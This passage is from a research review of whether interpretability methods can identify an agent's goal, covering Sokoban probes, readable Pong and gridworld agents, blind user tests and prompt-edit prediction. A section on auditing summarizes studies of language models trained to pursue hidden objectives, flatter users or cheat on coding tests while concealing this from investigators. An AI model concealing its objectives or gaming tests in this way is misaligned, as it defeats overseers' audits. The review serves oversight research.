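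The probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids. But when the researchers changed the model's activations to match a grid with the goal or the agent elsewhere, its moves changed only if they edited all the layers at once. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had worked did nothing. The researchers could read the goal's position but couldn't use that reading to redirect the model, whereas in Heist an edit that nobody could fully explain moved the agent reliably.

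In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write code. They decoded the next sub-task and transplanted it into another programming language, but the prompt had already listed the sub-tasks.

### Plans in Sokoban

The most thorough attempts to decode a game-playing network's plans use Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it.

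Bush and colleagues' smaller probes used only the network's 32 internal numbers for the square in question and had 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by themselves. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the network's internal numbers did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the moves. The Heist study would benefit from the same check, preferably with a rule that predicts the first key still on the screen.

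The predicted pushes join to form routes from boxes to particular targets. In some levels, the decoded route for a box switched to a different target during the first few steps. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which suggests that the network used the time to improve its plan.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

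In every successful case, the edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, and the agent still solved the level. Sokoban has no second goal that coincides with getting boxes onto targets, so these experiments could not have shown whether a method had identified the wrong goal. Reading the agent's plan in a confounded level would not reveal its goal either, because agents with either goal would plan the same route.

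Predicting a destination may also be harder than predicting the next push. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* tried to extend the Sokoban probes to a two-player game, to test whether one agent's network represents which corridor the other will choose. Its author later called the idea overly optimistic.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the probes with the channels in which they had found the agent's plans. In 10,000 situations, they edited the network to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. For box movements, edits using the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and edits using the probes in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They concluded that the probes had put some of their weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves well while partly misidentifying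 what produces them.

They also explained more than the other studies about why an agent prefers one option to another. In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so training favours short solutions. The channels that hold the plan contain no measure of a route's length, although an observer would probably say that the agent prefers short routes. The network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other, and a short route usually connects first.

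The agent therefore favours the route that connects first, which in ordinary levels is nearly always the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the mismatch with the training reward as harmless, but it has the same form as the mismatch between the coin and the wall. A probe could have identified the chosen route correctly in every level without revealing whether the agent favoured it for being short or for connecting first. Taufeeque and colleagues found the difference by tracing how the network's weights build a route, which nobody seems to have done for the Heist agent and its blue key.

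## Agents whose decision rules can be read directly

Tracing how a trained network makes its choices took a lot of work in Sokoban. An alternative is to build the agent from parts that people can read, so that any misleading cue it relies on appears in its rules. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents of this kind for Atari games.

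### From the screen to a decision tree

A SCoBot chooses each move in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the picture into a list of objects, with each one's position, previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, and the answers lead to an action.

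In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

PPO can't train an ordinary decision tree, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network to choose actions from the relations. They then distilled it into a tree, which they fitted to copy the network's choices. The tree plays the game, so its rules are exactly the agent's, but they may not describe how the network chose its actions. Across nine games, the SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary convolutional networks.

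### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBot that was good at Pong and found that it chose its moves mostly by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a slight delay, so an agent that stays level with the opponent also stays level with the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

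Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Pong is played to 21, and an agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. In the ordinary game, SCoBots averaged about 17, convolutional networks about 16, and random play −20.7. With the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and convolutional networks fell to the level of random play.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that has never seen the game without an opponent could fail for other reasons. A fairer test keeps the opponent in view but breaks the link between its movement and the ball's. In "lazy" Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tested convolutional PPO agents this way, and their average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, roughly from a 21–5 win to an 8–21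 loss. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so that opponent isn't harder to beat.

Random play against the lazy opponent scored −20.1, so the ordinary agents must still have had some useful skill, and "follows the opponent's paddle" is probably too simple a description of them.

Importance maps for the convolutional networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play, much as the coin had looked like a sensible target in the CoinRun maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the map for another strong Pong agent highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Neither kind of map would show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, but the tree does because it contains the comparison that the agent makes.

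To correct the agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. They also removed colours and some other concepts that they considered irrelevant, so the opponent's paddle wasn't the only difference. The new SCoBots could play whether or not the opponent was visible, which shows that an agent can win without seeing its opponent. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5, against 17.2 before, so nobody could have told the old and new agents apart by their usual scores.

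Nobody had planted this confound, so Pong is a better test of discovery than CoinRun, where researchers knew in advance which two goals to separate. Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had already found the problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, although Delfosse and colleagues called it previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own version of Pong with two computer opponents. One always tracked the ball, and the other moved at random while the ball travelled away from it. Agents trained against the first often beat it but did no better than random play against the second or a person. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball.

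They found this with an ordinary network and a change of opponent, so a readable agent was not essential. The tree added the explanation, which they could only guess at. To try to fix the problem, they made the ball three times as wide, and an agent trained against the less predictable opponent then learned to play well, even against people. This also fits the idea that the ball is hard to see.

It is debatable whether the Pong agents have the wrong goal. A SCoBot may be trying to hit the ball and using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is, or it may only be trying to stay level with that paddle. The tree would contain the same comparison in either case so, as with the cheese channels, knowing what information an agent uses isn't enough to determine its goal.

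### A tree that follows the wall

Copying a neural network into a decision tree can lose much of the network's skill. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) reports that in a spacecraft-landing game, a network scored 241 and the trees distilled from it scored −197 and −150. Marton's alternative, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly with PPO.

The difficulty is that PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments, and a small change to a yes-or-no question usually changes none of the answers. SYMPOL therefore stores a weight and a threshold for every feature at every question in the tree. When the agent plays, each question uses only the feature with the largest weight. If that feature has the value x and the threshold t, the answer is

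round( 1 / (1 + e^−(x − t)) ),

which is 1 if x is above t and 0 if it is below. When PPO calculates how to adjust the tree, it ignores the rounding, so small changes have an effect. The policy is an ordinary tree throughout, with nothing to distil at the end. The critic is still a neural network.

Marton used SYMPOL to look for goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent sees only a 3-by-3 block of squares, and each split in its decision tree tests whether a particular square in that block contains a particular object.

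The trained agent solved the level every time. Its tree showed that it had essentially learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid lava. It had no rule for finding the goal, so anyone reading the tree could predict that the agent would miss a goal placed elsewhere.

Marton checked this by moving the goal and the lava. In one level, the agent followed the wall until it got stuck at the lava. In another, it reached a square with the goal immediately to its left, walked past, and got stuck further on. The second level is much better evidence about the goal, because the agent could see the goal and needed only to turn and take one step.

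Marton then trained a new tree in levels with random goal and lava positions. Its rules are short enough to give in full:

- If the goal is immediately to the left or right, turn towards it.
- Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead, look for the goal diagonally ahead on the right. If it is there, turn left if there is lava on the right, and move forward if there isn't. If it isn't there, move forward if the goal is straight ahead and turn left if not.
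- Otherwise, turn right if there is lava straight ahead, and move forward if there isn't.

The new agent reached the goal in the test levels where the old one had failed, but its rules contain a mistake that doesn't show up in those levels. The second rule moves the agent forward into lava when there is a wall behind the lava, the goal is diagonally ahead on the right, and the square to the right is clear. Whether this happens depends on how the level generator places things, but a reader can find the mistake just by reading the rules.

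This demonstration is clear, but the case was easier than Pong because DistShift's designers built it to test this kind of failure and Marton knew what to look for. The demonstration also covers only one tree from each kind of training.

Marton argues that a distilled tree would be less trustworthy here because copying loses skill, but there was no such loss in DistShift. The network averaged a reward of 0.951, the distilled trees 0.952 and 0.954, and SYMPOL 0.939. A better argument against distillation is that in confounded levels, a tree that follows the wall could match every move of a network that heads for the goal.

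### Comparing agents that see different features

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, don't need a readable policy, only readable inputs, such as "destination" or "colour of the traffic light". Their method looks for situations where an agent would do better if it ignored one of these features:

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's value function gives a higher estimate than in any state one move away. These tend to be moments just before a large reward.
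2. Train a second network to play with different sets of features. In each episode, a program picks one set at random and hides the other features, so the network in effect learns a separate policy for each set.
3. Return to each critical state and force one feature to take a different value, which breaks its usual link with the others. Keep the altered state only if it is new enough to the agent.
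4. Let the original agent and each of the other policies play on from there for a few steps. Flag the state if the original does much worse than one of the others.

In the third step, a state's novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it occurred in the agent's recorded play, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic kept states with a novelty above 0.9. A state that occurred twice has a novelty of 0.71, so they kept only states that had occurred at most once.

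The fourth step compares the original agent with other policies because the altered task may be impossible, in which case they will all fail. If a policy that can't see a certain feature succeeds, that feature was probably misleading the original agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them at their destination. They added a description of the passenger that normally predicts the destination, and trained an agent with the destination scrambled, so it had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and tested about nine altered versions of each. It flagged four, one for each possible destination, where the agent was about to drop the passenger off. It flagged none of the pick-ups, which is correct because the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi.

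In a second game, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the light's colour in training, so the agent learned to copy the car. The method flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the light is red and the car ahead drives through it. The agent follows the car, while a policy stops if it sees the light but not the other car's action.

After both agents were retrained to use the features that the method recommended, the method flagged nothing in either. The driver had to ignore the other car only at a red light, since at other times it needs to know what the car is doing to avoid a crash. A single list of features for the whole game would miss that the right features depend on the situation.

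The scrambling makes the reference labels for these agents unusually reliable, because an agent can't use a feature that carries no information. It also makes the test easier than one with confounded levels, where an agent may use either feature or a mixture. Five features can form 32 sets, but the method only had to choose among the four that Gajcin and Dusparic supplied for the taxi and the three they supplied for the driver. Both lists included a set without the misleading feature.

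In practice, the method is closer to an automatic search for distinguishing levels than to a way of reading a policy. It needs the correct reward in each altered state, and it identifies misleading features by comparing how much reward agents earn. The runs lasted only three steps for the taxi and one for the driver, which is long enough to show an agent running a red light but too short to show whether it would turn back for a distant coin.

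### What the designer has to supply

All three methods depend on someone choosing the vocabulary. The SCoBot's tree showed its reliance on the opponent's paddle because the paddle was on the list of objects. If the paddle had been left off, the SCoBot could not have learned to use it, and its tree would have given no evidence that a convolutional network might rely on it.

The simplified Maze II is a harder case because many of those agents seemed to seek brightness in the image's green channel, which wasn't among the goals that researchers had listed. A tree could express that preference if it received separate numbers for red, green and blue, but not if it received only colour names such as "yellow". Delfosse and colleagues give SCoBots the separate numbers by default, though they removed them from the corrected agents because they considered colour irrelevant to the games. Removing such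 inputs makes a tree easier to read, but it also leaves fewer places where an unexpected preference could appear.

They reply that users can add new relations at any time, and that a learned object extractor could replace the one in their experiments, which reads positions from the game's memory. They simulated a less accurate extractor by hiding 5% of objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Agents that used a neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. They acknowledge that lists of objects don't capture the layout of a maze, which would be a serious limitation in most of the environments built to study goals.

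A readable agent may also learn a different goal from the network it replaces. Even two networks with the same design can end up with different preferences, so there is little reason to expect a tree and a network to agree. In Pong they did seem to share a shortcut. The tree helped in choosing a good experiment, changing the opponent, but only that experiment could show what the network was doing.

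In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the only way to expose an ordinary network's reliance on shortcuts is to alter the game. They tested many kinds of agent on simplified versions of Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stood still. People who had practised the originals did better on 13 of 15 simplified games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, at 20%, and colour changes hardly affected them, but they still failed at many games whose rules had changed. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing a game in terms of objects helps but isn't enough.

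Marton avoids the problem of replacement by using the tree itself as the agent, so there is no other policy to explain. This works if the tree plays well enough. In the spacecraft game, Marton's SYMPOL tree scored −57, better than the distilled trees but far below the network's 241. Marton notes that trees suit games with clear categories, such as "wall" and "lava", better than games that depend on physics.

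Tree size is another limit. Each extra level in a full tree roughly doubles the number of questions, and Marton reports difficulties beyond a depth of ten. Changing the first question can also change which branches the agent follows below it, which makes training unstable. With redundant branches removed, SYMPOL's trees for five control tasks averaged about 50 nodes, counting both questions and actions, which is few enough for a patient person to follow. Pictures are much harder because a question about a single pixel means very little. Marton suggests processing the picture with a pretrained network first, but then the tree's questions would be about that network's internal numbers, which someone would have to interpret. Combining many small trees could improve performance, but Marton accepts that a policy made of hundreds of trees is no longer readable.

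## Blind tests of whether a method identifies the goal

Marton already knew what kind of failure to look for in the DistShift tree, as did jbkjr and Langosco in the CoinRun reanalysis. People who know the answer can find support for it in almost any map or list of features. In a blind test, judges try to identify the agent's goal without being told the answer, and are scored on how often they are right.

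### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

The most direct test of this kind comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- one point for each dot eaten
- one point for each energy pill, and for each ghost eaten while it is blue
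- half a point for each time step survived
- minus half a point for each time step survived, which rewards dying quickly

They recruited 100 people online, and each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. The last column below includes only answers that participants were confident or very confident in.

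| Explanation | What people saw | Correct | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past play | A video of what the agent did from a similar position in training | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 27.8% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the picture that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 23.9% |

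Guessing would get 25% right on average. With 400 independent guesses for each explanation, the score would fall between about 21% and 29% in 19 tests out of 20, so the last two results are no better than guessing.

People did better than guessing with the reward forecast, but mostly because of one goal. They identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, since it was the only one with negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the next-action sentences, accuracy was 46.5% for the agent whose goal was to survive and about 23% for the rest, and people chose "survive" more than any other answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive.

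Even with the videos, people confused goals that call for similar play. When the agent's goal was dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts than chose dots. When its goal was to die, 45 of 100 answers were correct, 28 were pills and ghosts, and 21 were survival.

When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, most thought that the agent whose goal was to die was seeking dots. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people and networks treat as important for a given goal. A map with this mismatch is worse than an uninformative one because it leads people to the same wrong answer.

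People were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about next-action sentences, but only 28% of those answers were right. Of the 48 answers they were very confident about, 21% were right. Accuracy broadly rose with confidence only for the videos. How easy or understandable people found an explanation did not predict their accuracy either, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

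The participants were members of the public, and researchers might do better. But knowledge of AI and of the game, together with age, gender and education, explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

The test was also easier than one with confounded levels, because the four agents had different rewards and played differently. The best explanation was a video of the agent playing, but nobody tested how well people do by watching ordinary play. In CoinRun's training levels, a coin-seeker and an agent that runs to the right-hand end would produce nearly the same videos and reward forecasts, so the two explanations that beat guessing in Ms. Pac-Man would probably do no better than guessing there.

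Towers and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it matched the agent's training reward. That is reasonable when four rewards produce four visibly different styles of play, but it would give the wrong answer for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. They trained only one agent for each goal, so their 1,600 answers are about only four networks.

### Cues that nobody mentions

A judge in a goal test has a list of possible goals, but people often don't know what to suspect, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to every training image of one class, so a network could recognize that class by the cue alone.

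To test whether a network relied on the cue, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured how often its answer changed to the cued class. They counted the network as relying on the cue if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10% of the time. This works like a reference label because it depends on what the network does when the cue appears in images of other classes.

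Attribution maps highlighted the tag both in networks that relied on it and in networks that didn't. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. In a task about dog breeds, maps made with integrated gradients scored 0.79 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.77 for a normal one. Someone who saw only the first map could not have reliably told whether the network relied on the tag.

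They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible cues and told the other nothing. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Cue-reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Cue-reliant network, warning |
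|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People clearly rejected the cue-reliant network only when they had a warning and saw the importance of named concepts, including the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't work for cues that people don't suspect. That is a little too strong for the first two kinds of explanation, which lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 without any warning, making people hesitate but not reject the network.

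Anyone who has read about CoinRun has in effect been warned what to look for. Searching a map of a CoinRun agent for the wall is therefore the easier version of the task, and success is weak evidence that the same kind of map would help with an unfamiliar game.

### Searching for planted objectives

Some blind tests of language models have been harder because the judges had no list of answers to choose from. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that rate its answers in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about the objective, and that three of them identified the objective.

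The teams could have proposed almost any objective, so luck does not explain three successes. The cause is harder to identify because sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques, the test involved a single model, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both problems by using more models and replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any matched the planted behaviour.

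With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool generated many opening passages and had the model continue them as plain text, without using the model's internals.

Tools that read or edited a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests. Despite this good clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

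These results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained the same behaviours into models in several ways and found that a tool's success usually varied substantially with the training method. No method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), two models each showed a planted behaviour in 71% of tests, but one of them also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool could detect that kind of damage instead of the behaviour.

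In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that models already had, instead of planting new ones. One model misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's misleading input names caused the mistake, since the model made it in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

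They turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. A second AI saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would greatly change the behaviour. Edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points counted as true cases, and those that changed it by at most 15 points counted as false. The second AI could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders.

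None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. One tool's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Similarly, the CoinRun maps showed that the network responded to coins, but not whether coins affected where it went.

The edited prompts serve the same purpose as levels with a moved coin, so this test closely resembles the one needed for confounded games. However, it tests whether a tool can identify the causes of single answers, and a tool could fail at that and still identify a lasting goal.

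### Predicting a rule from ambiguous training

The closest thing to a fair test of this kind uses strings of brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to classify these strings as valid or invalid. A network could fit the training data perfectly by checking either whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or whether its brackets were properly nested. Strings like "())(()", which pass the first check but fail the second, appeared only in the final test.

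Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's rule without those strings by looking at its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much one position draws on the others. In some networks, a head singled out positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is the information needed to apply the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule. About a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

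They also checked predictions on networks they had set aside. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen network with the nesting rule ranks above a randomly chosen network without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction based on | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| The attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

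In the first column, predictions of the rule based only on the number of layers and a few other settings (last row) were better than predictions based on examining the network. Without that row, the column would look like a success for interpretability. Examining the internals was more useful when the settings were new.

In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions, again with two rules that fitted the training data. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings couldn't be used to predict which rule each had learned. A similar attention head still predicted the rule with a score of 0.76. This is good evidence that a network's internals can be used to predict how it will behave when two rules that fit its training data give different results.

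The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in the bracket networks, those with one type of head followed the nesting rule more, not less. A method can therefore pass a test of prediction even if its account of the mechanism is wrong. These networks also only sort strings or write questions, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with agents that pursue a goal over many steps.

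### What a fair test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a method can distinguish CoinRun agents that seek the coin from those that run to the right-hand end. A judge, either a person or a program, uses the method to help name each agent's goal.

The judge and the method should have access only to confounded levels, because a single level with the coin elsewhere could reveal the goal. Activation edits are a borderline case, because editing the activations to signal a coin behind the agent is nearly the same as moving the coin there. Karvonen and colleagues excluded edits from their test for this reason. The simplest approach would be to score methods that edit the network separately from those that only read it.

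The reference labels should come from distinguishing levels that the judge never sees. A researcher could use 50 levels in which the coin is well off the route and call an agent a coin-seeker if it fetches the coin in at least 45. An agent that fetches the coin 95% of the time would get that label in 96% of such tests, while one with a 71.4% rate, like the cheese-maze mouse, would get it only about once in 700 tests. Such an agent needs its own label, such as "mixed". Agents should also show that they are competent, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents did.

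The set must include enough agents with each goal. If 18 of 20 agents seek the right-hand end and the other two seek the coin, a method that always answers "right-hand end" scores 90% without examining any agent. Scoring the two groups separately would expose this failure, but random guessing would still get both coin-seekers right a quarter of the time.

With ten agents of each kind, giving the same answer for every agent scores 50%. A judge who guesses independently for each agent has a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right, so a score of 15 is fairly good evidence that the method works. The judge shouldn't know that the split is even, because guessing ten of each kind raises the chance of getting 16 or more right from 0.6% to 1.2%. Trying many methods also makes a lucky result more likely. If five useless methods are tested, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will score 15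 or more.

Twenty agents are also rather few. A method that is right 75% of the time, which would be impressive, would get fewer than 15 right in 38% of tests. With 40 agents, the researchers could require 27 correct answers. Guessing would meet that threshold 1.9% of the time, and the 75% method would miss it 10% of the time.

These figures assume that each agent comes from its own training run. Twenty answers about the same agent in 20 levels still cover only one agent. The test therefore needs several seeds for each goal, and preferably several training methods.

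The judge also needs the option of answering "some other goal". Li and colleagues expected their networks to follow one of two rules, but on strings where those rules gave different answers, 18 networks followed a third, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. A test with only two answers would have forced the judge to be wrong about these networks. Some of the agents in the test should have another goal, because otherwise a method that never gives this answer would not be penalized.

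Finally, the same judge should try to name the goals by watching the agents in the same levels, without using the method. If the levels are perfectly confounded, the judge should do no better than guessing. A higher score would mean that the behaviour reveals something about the goals, and the judge would have to beat that score when using the method.

A second baseline should use only the training history, as Brown and Young's method does. That method's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.092 when they fitted a separate value for every object to each agent's own choices. The difference is roughly how much a method that reads the network could improve on this baseline.

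### How existing studies compare

The table shows whether the main studies meet these requirements. For work outside games, "confounded" describes data in which researchers have not yet separated the possible explanations.

| Study | Method sees only confounded data | Labels from separating tests | Both goals present | Repeated training runs | "Other" answer possible | Baseline without the method |
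|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues (CoinRun maps) | Yes | Yes, later | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mini and colleagues (cheese maze) | No | Yes | Mixed agent | No | Yes | No |
| Marton (readable tree) | Yes | Yes | One of each | No | Yes | No |
| Brown and Young (training history) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Towers and colleagues (Ms. Pac-Man) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
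| Adebayo and colleagues (image cues) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (planted behaviours) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues (prompt edits) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (brackets) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Hilton and colleagues published their maps before anyone moved the coin, so their analysis was unintentionally blind, but it covered only one network and they didn't name a goal for it. Among the studies of games, Brown and Young's comes closest to a blind test of whether a method identifies the goal. However, their method doesn't examine the network, and they trained each agent with only one seed. Li and colleagues' study comes closest overall, but they compared their predictions with training settings rather than with what someone could learn by watching the networks process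 ordinary strings.

No published study, including those on world-model agents, seems to meet every criterion on the list. World-model agents learn to predict the results of their actions and use the predictions to plan.

Training 100 agents for the simplified Maze II would take less than three days on a single processor, so training time is not much of an obstacle. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek already trained on black backgrounds would be enough for a first test. Researchers could apply a method to those networks and the yellow-line training levels, without seeing the agents' choices between a red line and a green line, and predict which agents prefer red, which prefer green and which have no clear preference.
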